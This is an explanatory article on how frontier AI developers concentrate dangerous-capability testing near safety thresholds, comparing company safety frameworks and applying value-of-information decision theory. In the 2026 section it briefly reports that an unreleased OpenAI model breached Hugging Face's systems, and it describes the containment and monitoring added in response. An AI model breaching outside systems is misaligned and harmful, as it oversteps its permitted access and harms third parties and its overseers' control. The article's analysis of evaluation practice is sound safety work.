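# Concentrating Dangerous-Capability Testing on AI Models and Domains Near Safety Thresholds

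## What does it mean to concentrate testing near a threshold?

Before releasing advanced AI models, developers test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems. Some of these tests run automatically and are cheap to repeat. Others need specialists, laboratories or months of work with human volunteers, so a developer cannot practically run them on every model for every danger. Many developers therefore begin with a cheap automated test, called the screen, and reserve a more expensive investigation, called the deep assessment, for models that may be near a threshold, the level of danger at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. This concentrates effort where it can change a decision, but if the screen wrongly rules out a danger, nobody investigates it further.

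### Frameworks, domains and thresholds

The practice concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Most companies that build them have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The first such policy dates from September 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use.

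A framework sets out risk domains, which are areas of possible severe harm that the developer assesses separately. The three METR found most often were biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Within each domain, the developer usually sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which it has committed to stronger safeguards. Most developers describe these thresholds in words.

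OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. The help has to go beyond what that person could have got from the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found does not qualify. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy sets almost the same threshold and gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic technical background. In OpenAI's framework, inventing a new pathogen falls under a separate, higher threshold. The framework's wording dates from April 2025 and may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the document after its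 model Astra had come near a threshold for cyberattack.

A threshold of this kind describes what a person could do in the real world with the model's help. Automated tests measure this only indirectly, for example by the share of questions about laboratory procedure that the model answers correctly. That is largely why developers run a second tier of testing.

### What happens in each tier, and what it costs

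Screens come in two main forms. A question set poses hundreds of problems, often multiple-choice, and a program marks the answers. An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice computer system, and a program checks whether the model succeeded. Researchers call a fixed collection of such tests a benchmark. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Running it on a newly released model costs a fraction of that, though it can still be expensive when the model does a lot of computing before each answer.

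Deep assessment includes expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand to find out what harmful help it can give or what harmful acts it can carry out. They can follow up a promising answer, rephrase a question or notice an error that only a practitioner would catch. Red-teaming is good at showing that a dangerous capability exists. It is weaker evidence of how much the model would help people in general because it usually has no comparison group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In laboratory studies, someone has to make the procedure work with real cells and equipment.

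In an uplift trial, one group may use the model and a comparison group may not. Both attempt the same task, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Anthropic's reason for letting the comparison group use the internet is that a model's usefulness should be measured against the most accessible alternative. In some trials, participants only write plans. OpenAI described one such trial in January 2024 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. The company presented it as a possible "tripwire", a test whose result would signal the need for caution and further testing.

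Other trials take place in a laboratory and can require substantial resources. In the largest public one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. The participants worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory, and the scientists who judged their samples did not know which group a sample came from. Each participant was scheduled for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. Full attendance would have meant nearly 24,000 hours of paid participant time.

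The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers who ran it. That is about $12,400 per participant. It also took four people's full attention for more than a year, because they had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and find the volunteers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot that tested employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory on a single procedure with bacteria, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run.

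The tiers differ less in cost than one might expect. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million to build, and gives a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions. The LAB-Bench figure is well above SecureBio's range and above the cost of the trial. New models also often outgrow benchmarks within months, and someone must then pay for a harder one. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly simple once the participants are in place. According to the same post, the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, above all people who can run operations well.

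Time is the harder constraint. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new version of a model, but slower tests may not fit in the days or few weeks it typically has between the end of training and the planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way.

### One model, from screen to decision

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model and hopes to release it in three weeks. The model and its scores are invented, but the benchmark is real.

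Before testing begins, the developer sets a trigger score for each domain, which is the screening result that signals a threshold may be near. For biology, it uses ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench that asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. Human experts score 79% on it, according to METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are still behind the leaders. The template recommends setting trigger scores significantly below expert level, since a simple benchmark is only a rough guide to a dangerous capability. The developer chooses 60%. The gap between 60% and the score it would expect from a dangerous model is its safety margin, which allows for measurement error and further progress.

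The model scores 66% in biology but far below the trigger on the cyberattack screen, so the developer orders a deep assessment only for biology.

Biologists now spend days questioning the model to see whether its answers would help a beginner get past the points where beginners usually fail. There is not enough time for an eight-week laboratory trial before the release date. METR suggests running trials on their own schedule, perhaps twice a year and on several models together, and using the results to check how far the benchmark scores can be trusted. This works only if a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, and a company cannot withdraw a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

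After testing, the developer weighs the evidence and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must have safeguards in place before release, such as filters on user requests and better protection against theft of the weights. If it has not, the release goes ahead. When the evidence leaves real doubt, a developer following METR's template adds the safeguards anyway, or halts until it can.

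OpenAI followed a similar sequence with Astra in 2026. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing it. This finding led to stronger safeguards.

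### How the screen can go wrong

The imaginary model's 66% depends on how hard the developer tried to bring out the most the model can do in a test, which is called elicitation. The same model might have scored 52% and passed the screen without being flagged if the developer had asked each question once, provided no tools, and left its refusals of dangerous requests in place. A developer may switch off refusals, let the model reason at length, connect it to search or software, take the most common of many answers, or train it further on the task. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, but still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities because people keep finding better techniques after release.

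Good elicitation matters most for a rule-out test, in which a model's failure is evidence that it lacks a capability. Under METR's template, the task should be so basic to the dangerous capability that a model unable to do it very likely lacks the capability too. The model should also keep failing the task even after a serious effort to make it succeed. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model has the capability, because a model that can identify what every step of a protocol requires may still be unable to coach a beginner through it.

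Judging the screen itself requires looking at many models. Suppose the developer screens twenty over several years, and four have the dangerous capability. The screen flags three of the four, so its sensitivity, the share of capable models that it flags, is 75%. It also flags two of the sixteen harmless models, so its specificity, the share of models without the capability that it leaves unflagged, is 87.5%. The five flagged models go on to deep assessment, where experts can recognise the two false alarms. The developer releases the fourth capable model, a false negative, along with the harmless ones and has no occasion to discover the mistake.

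A lower trigger score would probably catch that model, but it would also produce more false alarms and take more expert time. How low a developer should set the score depends on how harmful each kind of error is. SecureBio argues that in biology a false negative is far worse than a false positive, because it may lead to a catastrophe rather than an unnecessary investigation. On that view, a screen should flag models readily, even if most of those it flags turn out to be harmless.

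Deep assessments can also miss dangers. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. So few people succeeded in either group that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is fair evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but little evidence for or against a moderate one. A developer that sends a model to the second tier gets better evidence, but should still ask how large a danger would have to be for the study to detect it.

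### Which models, and which domains

To concentrate tests near a threshold, a developer chooses both which models to assess deeply and in which domains. It could make either choice without the other. A company could select only by model, assessing its flagship deeply in every domain and skipping minor updates. It could also select only by domain, sending every new model to expert biologists and relying on automated scores for everything else.

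Skipping a model and skipping a domain rest on different assumptions. A developer that skips a model must assume it is no more dangerous than one already examined, which is plausible for a small update but less so for a model trained in a new way. Skipping a domain is justified only if the model is far from dangerous there, whatever it can do elsewhere. Strength in one domain is poor evidence of weakness in another, so the developer needs some separate measurement in each.

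The choice of domain can matter, as a study by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights shows. Before release, they tested for uplift in all four CBRN domains by having non-experts write attack plans and specialists grade them. Plans written with a model's help sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. If Amazon had reserved its deep assessment for biology, the weapons domain that developers' policies name most often, it would have missed that uplift. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists radiological weapons for further research, outside the domains the company commits to measuring at each covered deployment, though Amazon's result does not carry over to another company's models.

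## How do developers' safety frameworks divide testing into tiers?

A developer concentrating its testing must decide in advance what starts a test, what sends a model to the resource-intensive second stage, and who makes that decision. According to METR, companies' policies share commitments on when and how often to test, but the rules differ. Until 2026, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had examined in depth. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets the trigger scores beforehand. Google DeepMind first tested at regular intervals and later adopted trigger scores.

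### Anthropic's comparison with the last model assessed

From version 2.0 (October 2024) to version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained an explicit two-step test. In the first step, the preliminary assessment, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests in the risk domains corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. If neither condition held, the policy required no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

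Effective compute measures a model's progress as an amount of training computation. Developers improve their models partly by using more computation and partly by finding methods that achieve more with the same amount. To combine the two, they convert better methods into the extra computation that would have brought the same gain with the old methods:

effective compute = actual training compute × efficiency gain over the old methods

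Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice as much computation as its predecessor, using methods that reach the same performance with half the computation. The new model has 2 × 2 = 4 times the effective compute, which is just enough to meet Anthropic's first condition.

The developer has to estimate the efficiency gain, which it can do by plotting earlier models' performance against the computation that went into them, extending the curve, and finding the point that matches the new model's performance. The estimate depends on which measure of performance it plots. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, gave the model's error in predicting test text as an example, whereas version 2.0 referred to automated tests in the risk domains. A model can improve much more at predicting text than at laboratory troubleshooting, so a fourfold increase on one measure may not be fourfold on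 another.

The six-month condition covered progress that training computation does not capture well, such as better elicitation of a model after training. Anthropic had no precise measure of such gains, so it used elapsed time instead. The 2023 policy had set this interval at three months.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, so small increases in effective compute added up. If four successive updates each raised effective compute by half, the total after three would be about 3.4 times the starting point, and Anthropic could stop at the preliminary assessment. The fourth would bring the total to about 5.1 times, past the fourfold threshold, and require a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic had compared each update only with the one before, it could have kept making updates of this size without ever reaching the threshold.

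The comprehensive assessment had four parts:

- **Threat mapping.** Anthropic identified the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the capability to cause harm, and the points at which a model's help would matter.
- **Evaluations.** It ran tests that could provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and checked that poor results came from the model and not from a fault in the test.
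- **Elicitation.** Researchers tried to obtain dangerous help from a version without safety training, using resources that a realistic attacker might have.
- **Forecasting.** Staff estimated informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next comprehensive assessment.

The forecast made up for a weakness in the first step, which measured how far a model had advanced since its last assessment but not how close it was to a threshold. A model just below a threshold could cross it after a twofold increase, less than the fourfold increase that triggered a new assessment. If Anthropic expected a model to cross a threshold before the next round, it could not safely conclude that the model was far enough below it.

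Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, apply the stronger safeguards, and check that the model did not also need the next level. Under this rule, the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision based on a written report on the model's capabilities.

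This rule resolved doubt in favor of safety only in the second step. If a model did not qualify as notably more capable, Anthropic did not have to show anything further about the model's distance from a threshold. Anthropic relied on the earlier comprehensive assessment, so the protection was only as good as that assessment and the comparison with it.

### OpenAI's automated tests for every covered model

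Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which replaced the December 2023 beta in April 2025, divides testing into Scalable Evaluations, which are automated, and Deep Dives, which can involve human experts. OpenAI made this division because it was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up. It also explained that advances in reasoning could now unlock new capabilities with less additional training than before.

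OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report describes how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, what protects against that, and how well the protection works. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, even if only its own staff will use them. An existing model can come back into scope if the company lets customers fine-tune it, publishes its weights or adds a major feature.

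Smaller updates receive lighter treatment. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a compressed or fine-tuned version of a model already found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capabilities have risen significantly. An update with an "unexpectedly significant" increase does fall under the framework, but someone must first notice the increase, through some measurement or judgement made before the formal screen. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, decides whether the framework applies.

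Every covered model goes through the Scalable Evaluations before deployment. They measure proxies for the capabilities in OpenAI's three Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each evaluation has a trigger score, which OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". For biology and chemistry, the company prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for chemistry too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Domain experts developed these tests to cover the whole process of creating a biological threat, including troubleshooting laboratory work.

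Staff then compile the results in a Capabilities Report, together with anything that affects how far the scores can be trusted. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and can take one of three courses:

- It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
- If the scores stayed below their triggers, it can find that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action.
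- If it needs more evidence, it can recommend a Deep Dive.

A Deep Dive may consist of expert red-teaming, consultations with specialists, a laboratory study, an outside organisation's assessment, or anything else the group requests. A score above the trigger does not start one automatically. After a high score, the group can accept that the model has crossed the threshold and go straight to safeguards, which saves the work of proving the crossing beyond doubt. After a low score, it can still order a Deep Dive if the test seems unreliable. The framework does not specify what happens if a score is above its trigger but the group suspects a false alarm. The obvious course is to seek more evidence, since the framework ties a finding of "not crossed" to scores below the trigger.

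Deep Dives are also meant to validate the Scalable Evaluations. OpenAI describes periodic deeper investigations for this but doesn't set an interval. Cases that these evaluations miss will be found only if the company also examines some low-scoring models in depth.

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision on each release, and may act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

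Models at the two levels of danger also need testing at different times. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, so a test shortly before release can be early enough. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, so a screen at the end of training is too late. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before it is finished, OpenAI selects an intermediate version for testing.

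### Trigger scores at Google DeepMind and in METR's template

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This allowed a larger increase in compute between tests than Anthropic's rule did, but less time. For example, a fivefold increase within two months would have required a comprehensive assessment at Anthropic but would not have reached Google DeepMind's interval. Four months of fine-tuning with little added compute would have reached only Google DeepMind's.

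When tests run at fixed intervals, a model can improve unobserved between them. To allow for this, Google DeepMind planned to build a safety margin into its "early warning evaluations" so that they would flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. A developer that tests less often, or whose models improve faster, needs a lower trigger score so that the warning comes earlier.

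Version 2, from February 2025, set an "alert threshold" for these evaluations and no longer relied on the sixfold and three-month intervals. Google DeepMind would test its most powerful models regularly, and also test models that showed an exceptional increase in capability. When a model reached an alert threshold, the company would assess how close it was to the critical level, bring in internal or outside experts as needed, and draw up a response plan for its governance bodies to review. The company can therefore prepare safeguards while the model is still below the critical level. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which it follows in addition to the critical levels.

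METR wrote its template for developers behind the frontier, who may have few staff for this work and no earlier comprehensive assessments. Such a developer starts with low-cost tests and runs more expensive ones only if the model reaches a trigger score. This suits a newcomer better than Anthropic's method of comparing a new model with one already assessed comprehensively, because the newcomer only has to compare a benchmark score with a fixed number. The template's rule for cases of real doubt resembles Anthropic's.

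The developer does, however, have to choose the trigger score, which requires a view about how results on a particular test relate to a real-world capability. Anthropic could decide that a model had made a fourfold advance without knowing which score would signal danger. If the developer's view is wrong, it may apply its rule faithfully to every model and still overlook a dangerous one.

### What changed in 2026

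Anthropic dropped its two-step test in version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a model that is "significantly more capable" also triggers an assessment. Dates could already trigger a comprehensive assessment of a model under versions 2.0 to 2.2, but they matter more under version 3 because the company must reassess risk at regular intervals, even if no new model has made a large advance.

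OpenAI kept its tiers when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The new document explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

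Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covered models still take a suite of scalable evaluations before deployment, with performance levels that OpenAI sets in advance. OpenAI also considers expert red-teaming, consultations and costly outside evaluations when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. It acknowledges that some of the scalable evaluations can only rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and says it has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This resembles Anthropic's old rule for the comprehensive assessment, although OpenAI presents it as an example of caution, not a general obligation.

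The document also contains "risk tiers", which are levels of danger, not stages of testing. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, the second and third risk tiers largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical. The document covers a wider range of risks than the Preparedness Framework, including harmful manipulation such as influence operations. OpenAI considers monitoring after release more suitable for that risk than testing before release, so the two-stage procedure has only a limited role there.

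A model can fall under one of OpenAI's frameworks and not the other. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the legal definitions of a covered model, which depend partly on the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI applies the *Preparedness Framework* based on how likely a deployment is to reach a threshold. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

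OpenAI's handling of Astra later that year shows how the procedure works near the highest threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had previously placed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level. OpenAI added safeguards before making its final determination on 1 September. According to its August account, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work involving the model.

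Some evaluations of Astra met the new security requirements, but a significant number of research workloads had to wait until OpenAI moved them into safer environments. The company had particular reason for care because another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference, or model use, that it monitored. Deeply assessing a model that may be able to attack real systems therefore takes extra time and computing power, because the developer has to contain the model while finding out what it can do.

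These events also showed how old the framework was. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical level. When the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, most of the document still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI said it would extend the framework to bring together safeguards in training and deployment.

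OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.) Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a requirement would move the first decision point from the planned release to the training run.

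On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal use, it tests whether models behave as intended (alignment) and monitors their behaviour closely. On external release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

OpenAI continued to use the High and Critical levels in the meantime. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical in cybersecurity, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI rated two further models, released together, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to its assessment, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in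 AI self-improvement.

The table compares the four designs and the changes that followed in 2026.

| | Anthropic, versions 2.0–2.2 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Google DeepMind, from version 2 | METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts testing** | A new model, or an existing one as needed | A deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Regular tests of the most powerful models, or an exceptional increase in capability | A new model from a developer behind the frontier |
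| **First tier** | Preliminary assessment against the last model assessed comprehensively | Scalable Evaluations | Early warning evaluations | Low-cost tests |
| **What leads to the second tier** | Fourfold effective compute, six months of improvements, or an order from the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence | The model reaches an alert threshold | The model reaches a trigger score |
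| **Second tier** | Comprehensive assessment in four parts | Deep Dive | Closer assessment of the distance to the critical level, with experts as needed | More expensive tests |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's recommendation | Google's governance bodies review the response plan | The developer that adopts the template |
| **Change in 2026** | Risk Reports every three to six months and a "significantly more capable" trigger | Tiers kept in the *Frontier Governance Framework*; rewrite announced in August | Tracked Capability Levels added in April | – |

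## Why is a test worth most near a decision threshold?

A test benefits a developer when the result leads to a better decision than the developer would otherwise have made. A moderately informative result can change a close decision, but even a surprising one may not change the decision about a model that is almost certainly harmless or almost certainly dangerous. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this benefit in the 1960s, and physicians later used the same reasoning to decide which patients to test. It supports concentrating deep assessments on AI models near a decision threshold, and it implies that the models most worth testing are often ones that are probably safe.

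### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a test result instead of before. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, calculate it by comparing the best choice on present beliefs with the best choice once the result is known. A result that leaves the choice unchanged is worth nothing. The decision-maker averages over the possible results, weighting each by its probability, then subtracts the cost of the test to get its expected net gain.

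Raiffa and Schlaifer also imagine an experiment that reveals the truth with certainty. Its value equals the expected loss from the mistakes the decision-maker would make by acting now. No real test can be worth more than that, so a developer can reject a test that costs more without knowing how accurate it is.

The calculation requires measuring the cost of testing and the consequences of the decision in the same unit, but the unit need not be money. In one example, a clinic director measures both in patients cured.

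Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, called perfect information "clairvoyance" and in 1966 calculated its value for a company bidding on a contract. James Matheson extended the example in a 1968 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The company does not know what the work will cost or how low its competitors will bid. It expects to earn $281,250 if it makes the best bid it can given what it knows.

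Knowing its own costs exactly would raise the company's expected earnings by about $10,400, but the company would have to build a $20,000 prototype to learn them. Three runs of a computer simulation would raise expected earnings by only $2,270 but would cost $1,450. This option gave the highest expected earnings after costs of those Matheson compared, so a cheap, imperfect test can be a better buy than a thorough one.

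### Where perfect information is worth most

Developers face a similar problem under their frameworks. In the simplest case, a developer has to decide whether to add safeguards without knowing whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

Let p be the probability that the model is over the capability threshold. Let L be the loss if it is over and has no added safeguards, and let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless. L counts only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, less what they would have cost. The developer can go wrong in two ways:

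expected cost of leaving safeguards off = pL

expected cost of adding them = (1 − p)C

The two are equal when pL = (1 − p)C, which gives:

decision threshold = C / (C + L)

This is the probability above which adding the safeguards has a lower expected cost than leaving them off. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, gives the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. There, C is the cost of treating someone healthy, and the benefit of treating someone ill replaces L.

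Perfect information would prevent both mistakes, so it is worth the expected loss from the option the developer would otherwise have chosen, which is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)C. This value peaks at the decision threshold, where the two amounts are equal. Below the threshold the value is pL, which grows as p rises, and above the threshold it is (1 − p)C, which shrinks as p rises.

Suppose needless safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit and a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 19. The developer would then add safeguards if the probability that the model is dangerous, p, is above 1/20, or 5%. At that threshold, either choice has an expected loss of 0.95, so a perfect test is worth 0.95. If p is only 0.5%, the developer would leave the safeguards off at an expected loss of 0.095, and a perfect test is worth a tenth as much. If p is 50%, the developer would add safeguards anyway,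 and a perfect test is worth 0.5 because half the time it would show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

### The testing zone

Real tests are sometimes wrong, which limits the range in which testing helps. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the limits of this range for medicine. They are two probabilities of disease, calculated from the accuracy and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of treatment. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the patient's probability of disease is below the lower limit, and should treat without testing if it is above the higher one. The doctor should test and act on the result only if the probability is between the two.

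Take a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and keep C at 1 and L at 19. If p is 5%, the developer that follows the result can expect two kinds of cost:

missed cases: 0.05 × 0.2 × 19 = 0.19

false alarms: 0.95 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.095

With the test, the expected loss totals 0.285, compared with 0.95 without it. The test is therefore worth 0.665, or 70% of the value of perfect information.

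At the lower edge of the zone, a flag is only just strong enough to justify adding safeguards. At the upper edge, an unflagged result is only just reassuring enough to justify leaving them off. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for both edges. In the notation used here, they are:

lower edge = (1 − specificity) × C / [(1 − specificity) × C + sensitivity × L]

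upper edge = specificity × C / [specificity × C + (1 − sensitivity) × L]

With these numbers, the lower edge is 0.1/15.3, or about 0.65%, and the upper edge is 0.9/4.7, or about 19%. Outside that range, the test is worth nothing because, as the table shows, both results leave the probability on the same side of 5% and so lead to the same choice.

| Probability before the test | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | Value of this test | Value of perfect information |
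|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.095 |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% | 0.206 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 0.665 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 0.43 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 0 | 0.5 |

The physicians' primer gives an example from the upper end of the probability range, a man with typical angina (chest pain that comes with exertion), who has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it only to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at well below 76%, so neither result would change their decision to treat him.

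These figures leave out the price of the test. If it costs 0.2 units, the range of probabilities in which it is worth running narrows to roughly 2% to 15%. An expensive test is therefore worth running in fewer cases than a cheap one of equal accuracy. A much more accurate test can still be worth its higher price, and it may help at probabilities where the cheap test is useless.

Treating a test as simply pass or fail can make the zone where testing is worthwhile look narrower than it is. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that threshold models treat a test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed, although many tests give a graded result. For those tests, the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand, and ignoring this leads to too little testing.

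The same applies to a benchmark score. If a higher trigger score on the same benchmark flagged half of the dangerous models and only 1% of the harmless ones, a flag at p = 0.5% would raise the probability of danger to 20%, enough to justify safeguards. If a lower trigger score flagged 98% of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones, an unflagged result would be reassuring even at p = 50%. A developer who chose the trigger score to suit p would extend the testing zone to between about 0.1% and 57%.

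### Why the models most worth testing are probably safe

When L is much larger than C, the decision threshold is low. It is 5% when L is 19 times C, and 0.1% when L is 999 times C. Perfect information is worth most for a model at the decision threshold, which in these cases is 95% or 99.9% likely to be below the capability threshold. Most deep assessments of such models will therefore find that the model is not dangerous. A developer that considered this wasted effort, and moved its experts to models more likely to be dangerous, could end up testing models that should have had safeguards without further testing.

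The capability threshold is a level of ability and the decision threshold is a probability, so a model can be near one without being near the other. Suppose the developer's best estimate puts a model at the capability threshold, and the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Then p is 50%, far above a decision threshold of 5%. The test in the table would be worth nothing, and the developer should add safeguards straight away. The test is worth more for a model that appears somewhat below the capability threshold but could plausibly be above it.

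This is one reason to set a trigger score well below the score expected from a dangerous model. Another is the time between rounds of testing, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out. Even a perfectly accurate test would need a safety margin to cover that time.

The right place to test also varies with the severity of the harm. De Rooij and colleagues report a study in which doctors said whether they would test, treat or do neither for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For an unstable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of 3.4% and a testing zone from 0.08% to 23%. For a stable patient given the same test, the threshold was about 80% and the zone ran from 8% to 97%. A developer should expect the testing zone to differ between risk domains too, even if its tests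 are equally accurate in each.

The value of a test cannot exceed C, however large L is. The developer can always avoid the larger loss by adding safeguards, so the most a test can save is the cost of unnecessary safeguards. If a deep assessment would cost more than the safeguards, the developer should add them without doing the assessment. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are consistent with this reasoning. The limit is much higher if the only adequate safeguard is to halt development or delay a release for months, because C then includes the cost of the delay. The limit holds only if the safeguards work.

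### What the calculation assumes

A developer has to estimate p, usually from the screen and from tests on earlier models. Doctors face the same difficulty, and according to the physicians' primer, putting a probability on a patient's condition is "largely guesswork". If a developer underestimates p, putting it at 0.4% when the evidence supports 4%, it skips a test worth about 0.51 units. If it makes the opposite mistake, it runs an unnecessary test and acts on some false alarms, losing about 0.04 units plus what it spends on the test.

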